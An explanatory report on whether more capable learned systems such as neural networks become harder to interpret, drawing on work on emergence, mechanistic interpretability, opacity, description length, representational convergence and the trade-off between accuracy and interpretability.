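# Whether More Capable Learned Systems Are Harder to Understand, and What Is Gained by Explaining How They Develop

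## What is an emergent system, and what makes one opaque?

An emergent system is one whose abilities arise from the interactions of many simple parts, usually through learning or evolution, without anyone having designed them. Examples include brains, ant colonies and artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's language models and image classifiers. Engineers choose how a neural network learns and what it learns from, but they do not write the internal workings that result and often cannot explain them. Researchers in cognitive science, philosophy and machine learning disagree about whether such systems must become harder to explain as they become more capable, and about how far explaining how a system developed can make up for not being able to explain how it works.

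### Emergence in cognitive science

The psychologist James McClelland, an early builder of neural network models of the mind, starts from a common definition in *Emergence in Cognitive Science* (2010): an emergent property belongs to a system as a whole and to none of its components. The properties of water, for instance, are in neither oxygen nor hydrogen. *Letting structure emerge* (McClelland, Botvinick and colleagues, 2010) uses the example of an anthill. Its passageways can run from deep underground to 7.5 metres above ground, and no ant has a plan of them. Ants react to a build-up of certain gases by carrying grains of dirt outside, which lets the gas escape and creates the passageways as a by-product.

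Much of early cognitive science treated the mind as a machine that manipulates symbols according to rules. McClelland argues that the symbols and rules are approximate descriptions of what simpler processes produce. His examples include the schema, a mental template for a familiar kind of thing, such as a kitchen. In the 1980s his colleague David Rumelhart built a network whose units stood for properties of rooms, with connections that reflected how often those properties occurred together in rooms he and his secretary knew. When "bed" and "dresser" were switched on, the network settled into a stable pattern that included the other properties of a bedroom, although no part of it stored a bedroom schema. It could also handle unusual combinations, and a sofa fitted more easily into a bedroom than into a kitchen.

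The same approach extends to rules of grammar. A traditional account explains "baked" by a rule and "took" by a list of exceptions, while Rumelhart and McClelland's 1986 network produced both kinds of past tense from a single set of connections. Critics attacked the model heavily, and some still hold that the mind has two mechanisms, one for rules and one for exceptions. McClelland replies that the two-mechanism account has to list "kept" and "said" as exceptions even though they are nearly regular.

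His third case is the developmental stage. Children who predict which way a balance scale will tip seem to pass through distinct stages of understanding. McClelland found that a network whose connections change only gradually also speeds up and slows down in a stage-like way. The model's transitions are not fully abrupt, and he argues that children's aren't either when examined closely, though he grants that the work remains controversial. McClelland and colleagues describe a related network that learned facts about living things. It separated plants from animals first and only later told kinds of animal apart, though nobody had programmed that order. For a while it labeled a goat "dog", because dogs were the most frequent animal in its training.

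At the end of his article, McClelland raises the concern that a modeller can specify a system's starting state (up to some random initial values), its learning rule and every experience it receives, and may still not understand the resulting system. He credits the point to the computer scientist John Holland, citing the 1975 book in which Holland introduced genetic algorithms, programs that improve candidate solutions by mutation, recombination and selection. Holland was optimistic that fuller understanding would come, but McClelland leaves open the possibility that nobody will ever describe such systems succinctly. The neuroscientists Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording later supported that possibility with an argument based on compression.

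Holland returned to the subject in a later book, *Emergence*. His examples included neural networks and a 1957 checkers program that combined some very simple mechanisms and learned to beat its author, Arthur Samuel. In a 1998 review, *Game Rules, or, Emergence according to Holland*, Shalizi points out that Holland could show how simple mechanisms combine into composite ones, but any combination counts as a composite, and most are no easier to describe than their parts. Holland had no method for finding the few that make the system simpler to describe, and anyone studying the inside of a trained network has much the same problem.

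### How a network gets its abilities

A neural network combines many simple arithmetic operations. Its *parameters* are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between them, and a large language model has billions or even trillions. Nobody knows how to choose good values in advance, so training starts from random ones. The network predicts the word that follows a snippet of text, then a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely. This cycle repeats trillions of times. The *training recipe* consists of the network's architecture, its objective (here, predicting the next word), the learning rule and the data. Engineers usually save copies of the parameters during training, called *checkpoints*.

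A finished model's parameters are fixed, but its *activations*, the intermediate results it computes on the way to an output, change with each input. Researchers can read both, and can overwrite them to see what changes. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* points out that these numbers don't explain the model's behavior, because nobody can use them directly to predict its response to a new prompt. Interventions can also mislead, because researchers can sometimes alter a model's knowledge of a concept by editing one place even when they have strong evidence that the concept is stored in another.

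*Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as reverse-engineering a trained network by identifying the features, circuits and computational mechanisms behind its behaviour. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a particular combination of activation values, called a direction. A *circuit* is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

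A very small network makes these terms concrete. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center published in January 2026, includes a network with 432 parameters. It reads ten numbers one after another and outputs the position of the second-largest. After each number it updates the activations of 16 internal units, or neurons. Two of these neurons form a nearly isolated circuit. If *a* and *b* are their activations and *x* is the incoming number, each step computes approximately:

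- new *a* = max(0, *a* + *b*)
- new *b* = max(0, *x* − *a* − *b*)

Both neurons start at zero. The inputs 3, 5 and 4 take the pair to (0, 3), then (3, 2), then (5, 0). So *a* holds the largest number seen before the latest one (or zero, if all were negative), and *b* holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. "Largest number before the latest" is a feature, the wiring between the two neurons is a circuit, the multipliers of +1 and −1 are parameters, and the values 3 and 2 are activations. ARC's researchers worked out five of the sixteen neurons in this way. Most of the other eleven have denser connections, and the approach did not work on them.

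In large models a feature seldom corresponds to a single neuron. Researchers therefore train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and then check which inputs switch each feature on. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) criticises methods that decompose activations, such as sparse autoencoders, because the functions they use have a different mathematical form from the original network. This makes it hard to relate their explanations to the parameters that do the computing, or to predict the effect of editing those parameters. Such methods also have not yet reached a fully satisfactory level of *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation matches what produces the model's behaviour.

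### Capability, size and interpretability

*Capability* is how well a system performs tasks, on some stated measure such as accuracy or a benchmark score. A network's *size* is its number of parameters. *Interpretability* is how well people can understand and predict what a system does from an account of its workings. Larger language models tend to be more capable, so people can easily blame capability for difficulties that come from size, or the reverse.

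A system can be capable without being opaque. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) uses the calculator as an example of capability without intelligence. Calculators have long been better than people at arithmetic, and they are not opaque, since engineers designed their functions. A closer comparison comes from ARC, whose researchers generalised the circuits they had found and built a network by hand for the same ten-number task. The hand-built network is larger than the trained one (22 neurons against 16) and more accurate (99% against 95.3%), but it is much better understood because people chose its parameters for known reasons.

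Equally capable networks can also work differently inside, and accuracy is a poor guide to how complicated those workings are. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examines 30 networks that track, with 100% accuracy, whether the number of 1s in a sequence so far is odd or even. By the study's criterion, ten of the networks needed two units to carry the computation, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

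### Emergence without sudden jumps

Writers on language models often use "emergence" more narrowly than McClelland does. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues proposed calling an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Krakauer and colleagues recount the standard example of three-digit addition, where a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8% and one with 175 billion scored 80%. The jump may partly reflect the scoring. If an answer counts only when every digit is right, models can get steadily better at single digits well before their scores rise much. A follow-up study found that some of the reported jumps became smooth under more continuous measures, though other researchers doubt how widely this holds.

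Krakauer and colleagues think abruptness is the wrong thing to look for. In the older scientific usage, a system shows emergence when its parts organise in a way that allows a new, smaller description to predict its behaviour. Fluid dynamics, for example, describes water with a few bulk quantities instead of the position of each molecule, and this doesn't require an abrupt change. Emergence is harder to establish in language models because training adjusts every component individually on complex data. Good performance alone is therefore weak evidence, and Krakauer and colleagues want to see simpler, coarser representations inside the network. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey that compares the rival definitions, concludes that they differ more over where to look for emergence than over what it is.

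That may understate the difference for this report. If emergence requires a smaller predictive description, then every emergent ability has one by definition, which settles part of the question about opacity. McClelland's usage is more neutral because it requires only that the abilities come from simpler interacting processes, and it leaves open whether anyone can describe the result briefly.

### Two kinds of opacity

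The word "opaque" also has more than one meaning, and Søgaard's *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) distinguishes two. A network has *inference-opacity* when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives output *y* for input *x*. It has *training-opacity* when they cannot say how, in general, its parameters resulted from its training data. Søgaard compares this distinction to two ways a doctor might justify a cancer diagnosis, by pointing to a patch on the x-ray that looks like a tumour or by saying that past patients with identical symptoms had cancer.

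Søgaard then asks which properties of deep networks are enough to cause each kind of opacity. He starts with a model that everyone finds transparent and adds one property at a time. Removing a property from an opaque network and checking whether it becomes clear would be a poor test, since a second cause could keep it opaque. Similarly, a book that is hard to read because of both its topic and its long sentences stays hard after an editor shortens the sentences.

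He uses two such models, a small decision tree and a small Naive Bayes classifier. The decision tree is a set of nested if-else rules, such as rules that label red cylinders and blue boxes "1" and red boxes and blue cylinders "0". The Naive Bayes classifier weighs the evidence from each input property separately, using frequencies from the training data. A person can follow either model's decisions by hand and recompute its parameters from the data, regardless of the order of the data.

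| Property | What it means in a deep network | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Overwhelmingly many parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity | Calculation with continuous values | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Nonlinear decision boundaries | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Internal variables without a defined meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality | Training on small batches in a particular order | No | Yes, if the order affects the result |

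Søgaard argues that a large model can be hard to understand even if someone could inspect its million parameters one by one, as with Naive Bayes, which treats each input property independently. When such a model classifies film reviews, a reader can accept that four positive words outweighed two negative ones, or that eight outweighed four, but a long review contains more relevant words than short-term memory can hold. A decision tree with thousands of nested conditions is hard to follow for the same reason. Size alone does not cause training-opacity, because each parameter of a huge Naive Bayes model is still a simple statistic that anyone can recompute.

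Neither continuity nor nonlinearity is enough to make a model opaque, since small Naive Bayes models calculate with continuous probabilities and small decision trees are nonlinear, yet both can be understood. Søgaard also considers the ReLU, the most common nonlinear function in deep networks, which follows a straight line on one side of a threshold and a different rule on the other, much like a simple tax system. He chains two functions of this type. The first turns *x* into 3*x* + 4 if *x* is above 30 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The second multiplies the result by 4 and adds 3 if that result is above 15, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Together they return *x* up to 15, 4*x* + 3 from there to 30, and 12*x* + 19 above 30, which is no harder to follow than a small tree.

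Instrumentality is the complaint that the units inside a network do not stand for anything. Søgaard likens such a unit to the concept of mass, which can be shorthand for volume times density. A decision tree with a "mass" node remains readable. If a unit combines very many inputs, its meaning may be hard to grasp, but he counts that as a problem of size.

On Søgaard's account, incremental training makes even a network with two parameters training-opaque. Thousands or millions of examples may each have shifted both values, the outcome can depend on their order, and developers often do not record that order. ID5R, an algorithm that builds a decision tree one example at a time, produces the same tree whatever the order, so its incrementality does not make it training-opaque. Incrementality does not affect inference-opacity, since two identical networks with different training histories are equally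 hard to interpret. A full record of training would in principle remove this source of training-opacity, though for a large network the record would be far too big to take in.

The test's weak point is that it adds one property at a time, while deep networks usually have several at once. Søgaard replies that many networks lack one of the five properties (some use no nonlinear functions, others use two-valued parameters), and that some other learning algorithms combine instrumentality with incrementality and are still easy to read when small. He has found no small inference-opaque model in the literature, and he offers what he calls a bold hypothesis that none exist.

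This is decent evidence about small models, but it is less convincing on whether size alone makes large ones opaque. A million linear steps applied in sequence to a single number reduce to one linear step that anyone can read, whereas a million ReLU steps may not simplify at all. Søgaard would call the long chain a case of size, and he accepts in a footnote that depth adds complexity through interactions, but the example suggests that size combined with nonlinearity has an effect that size alone does not. ARC ran into this problem when estimating a network's error rate. For a network with 10 parameters, its researchers divided the possible inputs into regions where the network behaves linearly, checked each region, and derived an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured one. They note that the method breaks down for much deeper networks because the number of regions grows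 exponentially with depth.

The hypothesis also does not define "small" as a number of parameters. Søgaard regards 50,000 as clearly too many. The largest AlgZoo network that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32, and despite substantial effort they have not reached that point with the 432-parameter network. This does not refute Søgaard, because ARC's standard is much stricter than his. He requires that experts can say why the model gives its outputs, whereas ARC requires an estimate of the model's accuracy, deduced from its structure, that leaves no more surprise than the optimisation behind the model can account for. By ARC's standard, networks become opaque somewhere between a few dozen and a few hundred parameters, even when their task is as simple as finding the second-largest of ten numbers.

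## Does greater capability rule out a short description?

ARC's trouble with a 432-parameter network might only reflect the methods that researchers have today. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, give a reason to think that better methods may not be enough for the most capable systems. The capability they have in mind is breadth, meaning roughly human-level performance on a wide range of tasks. Their argument has six steps:

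1. So far, people have only reached a meaningful understanding of a system when they had a compact description of it.
2. Some tasks have a compact solution. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses.
3. Go has no known compact solution. It has more than 10^(10^48) possible games, and people have long tried to distil good play into instructional books, largely without success.
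4. A network that plays Go well reflects the complexity of Go.
5. A broadly capable system should be harder to compress than a Go program or an image classifier, since people can do both jobs.
6. Such a system also has to store facts about a complicated world, many of which follow from no general principle. Adults know that balloons consist of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them, and nobody is born knowing this.

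Lillicrap and Kording conclude that broadly capable systems are probably hard, perhaps impossible, to compress into a small size, though they don't claim to have a proof. Simplifying the systems doesn't solve the problem, because the simplified versions tend to perform poorly in complex domains. Someone may still find an intermediate language in which engineers could write a strong Go program without training it. For now, Lillicrap and Kording recommend that neuroscientists study how brains learn.

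### Is compactness the right requirement?

Ierusalem and Senin (2019), in *What Does It Mean to Understand?*, reject the first step. They imagine a model with 1,000 weights and 10,000 lines of code. The weights are more compact, yet people would understand the code better. They think this is because programmers know every level of the code, from single instructions to the whole program, and can trace how a mistake at one level affects the others. They add that understanding a network's code is not the same as understanding the network. Their reply is a few pages of numbered aphorisms with no experiments, but the example is good. ARC's hand-built network is a real case of the same thing, since it is larger than the trained one but easier to understand.

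The 10,000 lines are manageable because they divide into parts. A programmer can read one function, sum it up in a sentence and forget the details while reading the next. So a person can understand a long description if they can take it in piece by piece and the pieces combine in simple ways. Lillicrap and Kording are right that nobody understands a million unrelated numbers, but requiring the whole description to be compact is too strict.

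### Large games with short solutions

The number of possible games doesn't reliably indicate how long a description of good play has to be. Tic-tac-toe is one example, and Nim is a better one. In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The heaps can be as large as the players like, so the number of possible games has no upper limit. Yet a player can play perfectly by following one rule, which is to write the heap sizes in binary and leave the opponent with an even number of 1s in every column. From heaps of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), the winning move is to reduce the 3 to 1.

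A rule of play in Go can eliminate far more than half of the possible games, because it applies at every move. Lillicrap and Kording reason that in a game this large, knowledge that halves the number of allowable games is essentially useless, since half of 10^(10^48) is still unimaginably large. Their smaller estimate, which covers only reasonably probable games, assumes 800 moves with 100 options each, or 10^1600 games. A rule that eliminated half the options at each move would leave 50^800 games, or about 10^1359, which reduces the total by a factor of about 10^241.

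Their better argument concerns the value of each rule. A tic-tac-toe player can rank the three rules by importance and stop there. They suggest that the usefulness of rules in Go has a heavy tail, meaning that whatever small set a player has learned, the remaining rules would still improve play considerably. They illustrate this with a diagram but don't measure it. The nearest thing to a measurement in their paper comes from image recognition, where engineers could not readily compress networks trained on the ImageNet benchmark below about 100,000 free parameters, and the compressed networks were still not readable.

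Equally capable networks can work differently inside, so a short policy for a task wouldn't explain every network that performs it. Evidence about tasks is therefore only indirect evidence about whether any particular trained system has a short description.

### Descriptions that are short but unusable

Go has a short exact solution. A program can list every legal move, every reply to it and so on to the end of the game, and then choose the move with the best guaranteed result. The code would fit on a page or two. But Go has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions, so no computer could ever finish the search. A table of the best move in every position would be quick to consult, but it would have far more entries than the observable universe has atoms.

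Computer scientists can state the difference exactly. The *description length* of a function *f*, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that computes it:

- K(*f*) = the length of the shortest program that outputs *f*(*x*) for every input *x*
- K_t(*f*) = the length of the shortest program that does so within *t* steps for each input

Tightening the time limit can never make K_t smaller, because it only rules programs out. For perfect Go, K is small, but K_t with a realistic limit is unknown and may be enormous. Lillicrap and Kording's claim has to be about K_t. Their wording supports this reading, since they say Go lacks a known compact expression for the "instantaneous valuation" of a position. A human reader has a particularly tight limit, because people can carry out only a modest number of steps by hand.

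Showing that a short description exists is also much easier than showing that none does. Finding a short program proves that one exists, but no general procedure can compute K, and computing K_t by trying every short program is infeasible. The fact that we know of no compact account of Go, or of a trained network, is therefore weaker evidence that none exists than it might sound.

### AlphaGo Zero and language models

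DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go without any human games. Its designers supplied the rules and a learning program, and the system played against itself, starting from random moves. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaZero later extended the method to chess and shogi.

Nobody can read a Go strategy off the network's millions of parameters. But the training code, the rules of Go and the starting value of the random number generator determine those parameters, apart from small irregularities in how parallel hardware does arithmetic. The code, rules and starting value fit in a small file, so if there is no time limit, the instruction to run that file is a short description of the finished network. The computer scientist Charles Bennett called such objects *logically deep*, meaning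 that their short descriptions take a very long computation to unfold.

A language model's training code is short too, but reproducing the model also requires its training data. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 (2024) on over 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 16 gigabytes. At roughly four bytes per token, the text takes up about 60 terabytes, several thousand times as much. Compressing the text would narrow the gap but not close it. So the full recipe for a language model, including the data, is much longer than the model itself.

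| Description | Length | Computation needed to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search for perfect Go | A page or two of code | Far more than any computer could do |
| Table of the best move in every Go position | About 2 × 10^170 entries | One look-up |
| AlphaGo Zero's training recipe | Short code and the rules of Go | Days of self-play before the first useful move |
| AlphaGo Zero's trained network | Millions of parameters | Well under a second per position |
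| Llama 3 8B's training recipe | Short code and about 60 terabytes of text | Over a million processor-hours before the first useful word |
| Llama 3 8B's trained network | 16 gigabytes | Well under a second per token |

Lillicrap and Kording themselves say that papers on such systems describe the architecture, the loss function (a measure of error that training reduces) and the learning rule in small, understandable equations, but only point to the source of the data. They write that someone could read all the images and labels aloud to another person without the listener grasping them as a whole.

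AlphaGo Zero is opaque and very capable, measured by playing strength, yet its complete recipe is short. It became complex by working out the consequences of a few rules. This doesn't refute the claim about broad capability, because everything there is to know about Go follows from its rules. Broad capability also requires facts that no amount of self-play would reveal, such as what balloons are made of.

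### Stored facts and the procedures that use them

A telephone directory has no short description. Nobody can derive the numbers from the names, so a complete account has to list them all. Yet a directory is easy to understand, because the procedure for using it is simple and doesn't depend on the entries. Storing many facts makes a system's full description long, but it doesn't by itself make it hard to explain how the system works.

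Rough figures in Lillicrap and Kording's paper suggest that facts could account for much of the length. They cite an estimate that people know about 30,000 categories of objects, and suggest that people may know megabytes about each. At one megabyte per category, that would be 30 gigabytes. They put a person's knowledge of their own language at more than a megabyte, citing a 2019 estimate by Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi in which the meanings of words take up about 12 million bits and grammar fewer than 1,000.

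*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a more hopeful conjecture, that humans can understand the generalising algorithms neural networks learn. It calls this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and considers it implicit in the whole field of interpretability. The conjecture covers only algorithms that generalise, so it could be true even if a model also held gigabytes of irreducible detail. Neither this conjecture nor Lillicrap and Kording's expectation about broad systems has been proven.

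The separation is also much cleaner in a directory than in a neural network, where researchers can edit a concept successfully and still draw the wrong conclusion about where it is stored. Some abilities may not divide this way. Judging a Go position draws on many regularities, each with exceptions, and it is hard to say whether these are facts about Go or steps in a procedure. If the heavy tail exists, it probably consists of items like these.

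### Weak emergence and computational irreducibility

Two ideas from the study of complex systems may seem to rule out short accounts. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau calls a large-scale property of a system weakly emergent if simulation is the only way to derive it from the system's small-scale rules and external conditions. The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if no method can find its outcome with substantially less computation than the process itself uses.

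The Game of Life has simple rules, but some of its patterns are much harder to predict than others. It is played on a grid of cells. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. One five-cell starting pattern, the R-pentomino, keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles down. Nobody knows how to work out that number without running the rules. Another five-cell pattern, the glider, reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. If nothing gets in its way, anyone can work out that it will be 1,000 cells further along after 4,000 steps, without simulating any of them.

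A system with no general shortcut can still have useful partial descriptions. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed this in 2004 for one-dimensional relatives of the Game of Life. They grouped cells into blocks, discarded some of the detail and found simpler rules that correctly predicted the large-scale behaviour. This worked even for a system that can carry out any computation and therefore has no general shortcut.

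In trained networks, irreducibility may be a bigger obstacle to working from the recipe than to working from the finished system. Running a finished network on one input takes little time, but even with the complete recipe, AlphaGo Zero's designers could not have worked out which openings it would favour without training it. No one has proved that the training of any large network is irreducible, however, and regularities like the glider may exist in training too.

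Lillicrap and Kording doubt that partial accounts will explain much about brains. Temperature and pressure summarise a gas well because its atoms are interchangeable and past events soon stop affecting them, whereas each brain cell may be unique and still be affected by events from as far back as birth. They accept that a simplified model of eye movements, for example, could help with prediction. But they think no compact model could itself perform tasks whose environment nobody can describe compactly.

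This is probably true, but it holds explanations to a high standard. An account of a system can help people predict, exploit or repair it without being able to do the system's job. In 2022, for example, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human player. The attack it found exploits KataGo's misjudgement of groups of stones that form a closed loop. That weakness can be described in one sentence. A strong amateur learned the attack and used it to beat leading Go programs without a computer's help. The description wouldn't teach anyone to play Go well in general, but it lets people predict a serious error in a system that nobody fully understands.

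### Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

Another argument is that systems may become less idiosyncratic as they become more capable. Many networks could tell a circle from a square on a plain background, and in quite different ways, but far fewer could sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins generalise this into the *contravariance principle*: the harder the task, the fewer solutions it has, and the more likely any two of them are to be alike. The varied solutions among the 30 parity networks fit the principle, because parity is an easy task.

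If this is right, researchers might have to work out the shared structure only once, and could then reuse much of the explanation for other capable systems. But shared structure need not be short. A task's only solution may be extremely long, as it is for reciting a telephone directory. If a computer can list all the solutions to a task and there are about 1,000 of them, a description of the task plus ten extra bits is enough to specify any one of them. This again sets no limit on the time needed to find the solutions, and for a broad task, the task description would have to include much of the world.

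*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to modern networks. It proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which it compares to Plato's ideal forms. It suggests three causes: training on more tasks rules out more representations, larger networks are more likely to reach the best one, and deep networks favour simple fits to the data, more strongly as they grow. The first cause reverses the role that breadth plays for Lillicrap and Kording, because a broader system has more facts to store but may have fewer ways to organise them.

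Huh and colleagues test whether different models represent the same things as similar. They compare vision models with language models using 1,024 pictures and their captions. For each picture, they find the ten others with the most similar activations in the vision model, and they do the same for its caption in the language model. The score is the average share of neighbours that appear on both lists, so identical lists would score 1 and random lists about 0.01. Language models that were better at predicting text had higher scores when compared with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more of a set of visual tasks were also more similar to one another. The highest score between a language model and a vision model was only 0.16, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. They also expect that special-purpose systems might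 not converge, because a narrow task may allow shortcuts.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" shows that, in an idealised world where every kind of data records events without loss, certain learning methods arrive at the same similarities between observations whatever kind of data they use. Up to a constant, the similarity of two observations *a* and *b* becomes log[P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*)P(*b*))], which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. The formula is short, but its probabilities have to come from the world, so even if systems converged completely, most of the description would still be in the data.

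### How strong is the evidence for convergence?

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence that representations converge as overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what they converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, is more sceptical. It objects that some of the apparent convergence may come from spurious correlations, and argues that a sound account would have to examine how representations function within the whole system.

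Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two ways that size can make networks appear to agree. With a fixed number of examples, wider networks score higher on many measures even if their activations are unrelated. Deeper networks offer more pairs of layers to compare, so the best-matching pair scores higher by chance. They estimated the chance level by shuffling which picture went with which caption, and rescaled the scores so that chance counted as zero. After this correction, across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between language ability and linear CKA, a common measure of overall similarity, fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between language ability and shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

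Even agreement about neighbours may be cruder than it looks. With only 1,024 pictures, two models can agree on the nearest neighbours of a car because the collection contains few other cars. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million, and agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With more cars to choose from, a vision model might pick out a car in the same pose, while a language model picks out a caption about the same make. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, agreement stayed stable, so the two kinds of model do share broad categories.

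The study also found that in newer language models, agreement with vision models levels off as scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge rise. The upward trend partly continues when capability is measured by the older tests of text prediction and common sense.

These disagreements are not settled. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates agreement about relations from agreement about distances, and finds shared relations across the whole collection as well as among close neighbours. It measures relations across the whole collection with a minimum spanning tree, the network of links that connects all the items with the least total length. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that about 88% of the links shared between vision and language models join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the measure adds little. They also question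 the result of Gröger and colleagues, because correcting the score of the best-matching layers can remove a trend with model size that survives when one compares middle or final layers. They therefore regard overall convergence as an open question.

Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop that Koepke and colleagues found to the finer comparison that a larger collection requires. A difference between pictures and text remains, because pairs of models of the same kind still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the same enlarged collections. Six language models from different families ranked the similarities among items within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, which is more encouraging for anyone trying to explain such models. But two models could rank similarities alike and still compute their answers differently.

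In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) offer theorems that apply to individual units. They consider two networks whose activations in two adjacent layers can be converted into each other by a linear formula. They measure a task's difficulty by *m*, the smallest number of units a layer can use to perform it. If the layer has *d* units and the other conditions hold, at least a fraction *m*/*d* of them have an exact counterpart in the other network, up to rescaling. For a task with *m* = 90, this guarantees a match for at least 90% of the units in a layer of 100, but only 0.9% in a layer of 10,000.

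The result is therefore strongest for networks with few units to spare. Today's large networks probably have more to spare, since engineers could shrink image classifiers with millions of weights to about 100,000 parameters. Convergence also doesn't answer Lillicrap and Kording, because a harder task, on this measure of difficulty, is one that forces a layer to use more units. The networks that solve it may become more alike, but each also has more working parts to describe.

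## Must an understandable model be less accurate?

If harder tasks need models with more parts, choosing a model that people can understand may mean accepting more mistakes. Much of the literature treats this trade-off as a fact. A well-known chart from DARPA, the American defence research agency, suggests that the best-performing learning methods are the hardest to explain. But the philosophers Grote and Buchholz write in *Shaking up the dogma* that they know of no proof that the trade-off exists. A proof would be difficult because interpretability, unlike accuracy, has no precise definition.

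### From Breiman to Rudin

The classic statement of the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is the statistician Leo Breiman's *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). One culture, to which he thought nearly all statisticians belonged, assumes a fairly simple formula for how nature produced the data and draws conclusions from the formula's coefficients. The other judges an algorithm only by how well it predicts new data. Breiman gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability. He gave random forests, in which many trees grown on random selections of the data vote on the answer, an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability. Compared with a single tree, a forest cut the error from 17.1% to 6.2% on handwritten digits, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on diabetes records.

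Breiman also noticed that many models often fit the same data about equally well. There are 142,506 ways to choose five variables out of 30 for a regression, and many of the resulting models may fit almost as well as the best one. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses tell incompatible stories about the same crime. He saw it as a problem because the variables that appear to matter differ from model to model.

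In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin used the same effect to argue against the trade-off. The *Rashomon set* contains every model in some large class whose error is within a small margin ε of the lowest:

- Rashomon set = all models *f* with error(*f*) ≤ lowest error + ε

Rudin argues that when this set is large, it often contains at least one model that people can understand. Choosing that model lowers accuracy by at most ε.

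A large Rashomon set might still contain no readable model. Suppose one model in a million is readable and the set contains ten million models. About ten of them should be readable if readable models are spread evenly through the class, but none will be if all the readable models predict badly. So the argument depends on how readable models are distributed, which varies from problem to problem. Random noise in the outcomes strengthens Rudin's case because it limits how much more accurate the best model can be than the others.

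Rudin's main example is a noisy problem, predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again. Courts in the United States use a proprietary program called COMPAS for this. Rudin's alternative, three rules based on age and number of past crimes (with sex as an optional input), is as accurate as COMPAS, but neither is very accurate. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, and that a linear formula using only age and previous convictions was right about 67% of the time. If the records contain little else that predicts arrest, a more complex model can't do much better. The example is therefore weak evidence about tasks where the data contain more predictive information.

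Rudin limits her claim to structured data with naturally meaningful variables, such as a person's age. The brightness of one pixel in a photograph isn't meaningful by itself, so a short rule about pixels would be easy to read but useless for recognising cats. Similarly, the twelfth word of a text means little without the others. A model for images or text has to build its own meaningful variables, and these are the features that researchers struggle to identify inside neural networks. Breiman's results fit this pattern, since the forest gained far more on digits than on diabetes records.

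Rudin and others have tried to extend the approach to images using a network that compares parts of a picture with prototypes it has learned. A version for breast scans was almost as accurate as the best available models. Grote and Buchholz point out that this changes the meaning of "interpretable", because a doctor can see which prototype a lump resembles, but a deep network still computes the resemblance.

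### When does a restriction cost accuracy?

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, analyse the trade-off without defining interpretability. They suppose only that someone has judged each model in a class *H* to be interpretable or not, without looking at the training data. The interpretable ones form a smaller class, *H*_I. A learner then picks the model that makes the fewest errors on the training data, either from *H* or from *H*_I. Its error on new data is the sum of two parts:

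- The *approximation error* is the lowest error that any model in the class could achieve.
- The *estimation error* is the extra error that arises because the learner had to choose on the basis of a limited sample.

Restricting the class can never lower the approximation error, because every model in *H*_I also belongs to *H*. But it can lower the estimation error, because a smaller class contains fewer models that fit the sample by luck. A standard upper bound on the estimation error scales roughly as √(*d*/*m*), where *m* is the number of training examples. The *VC dimension*, *d*, measures the flexibility of the class as the size of the largest set of examples that its models can label in every possible way.

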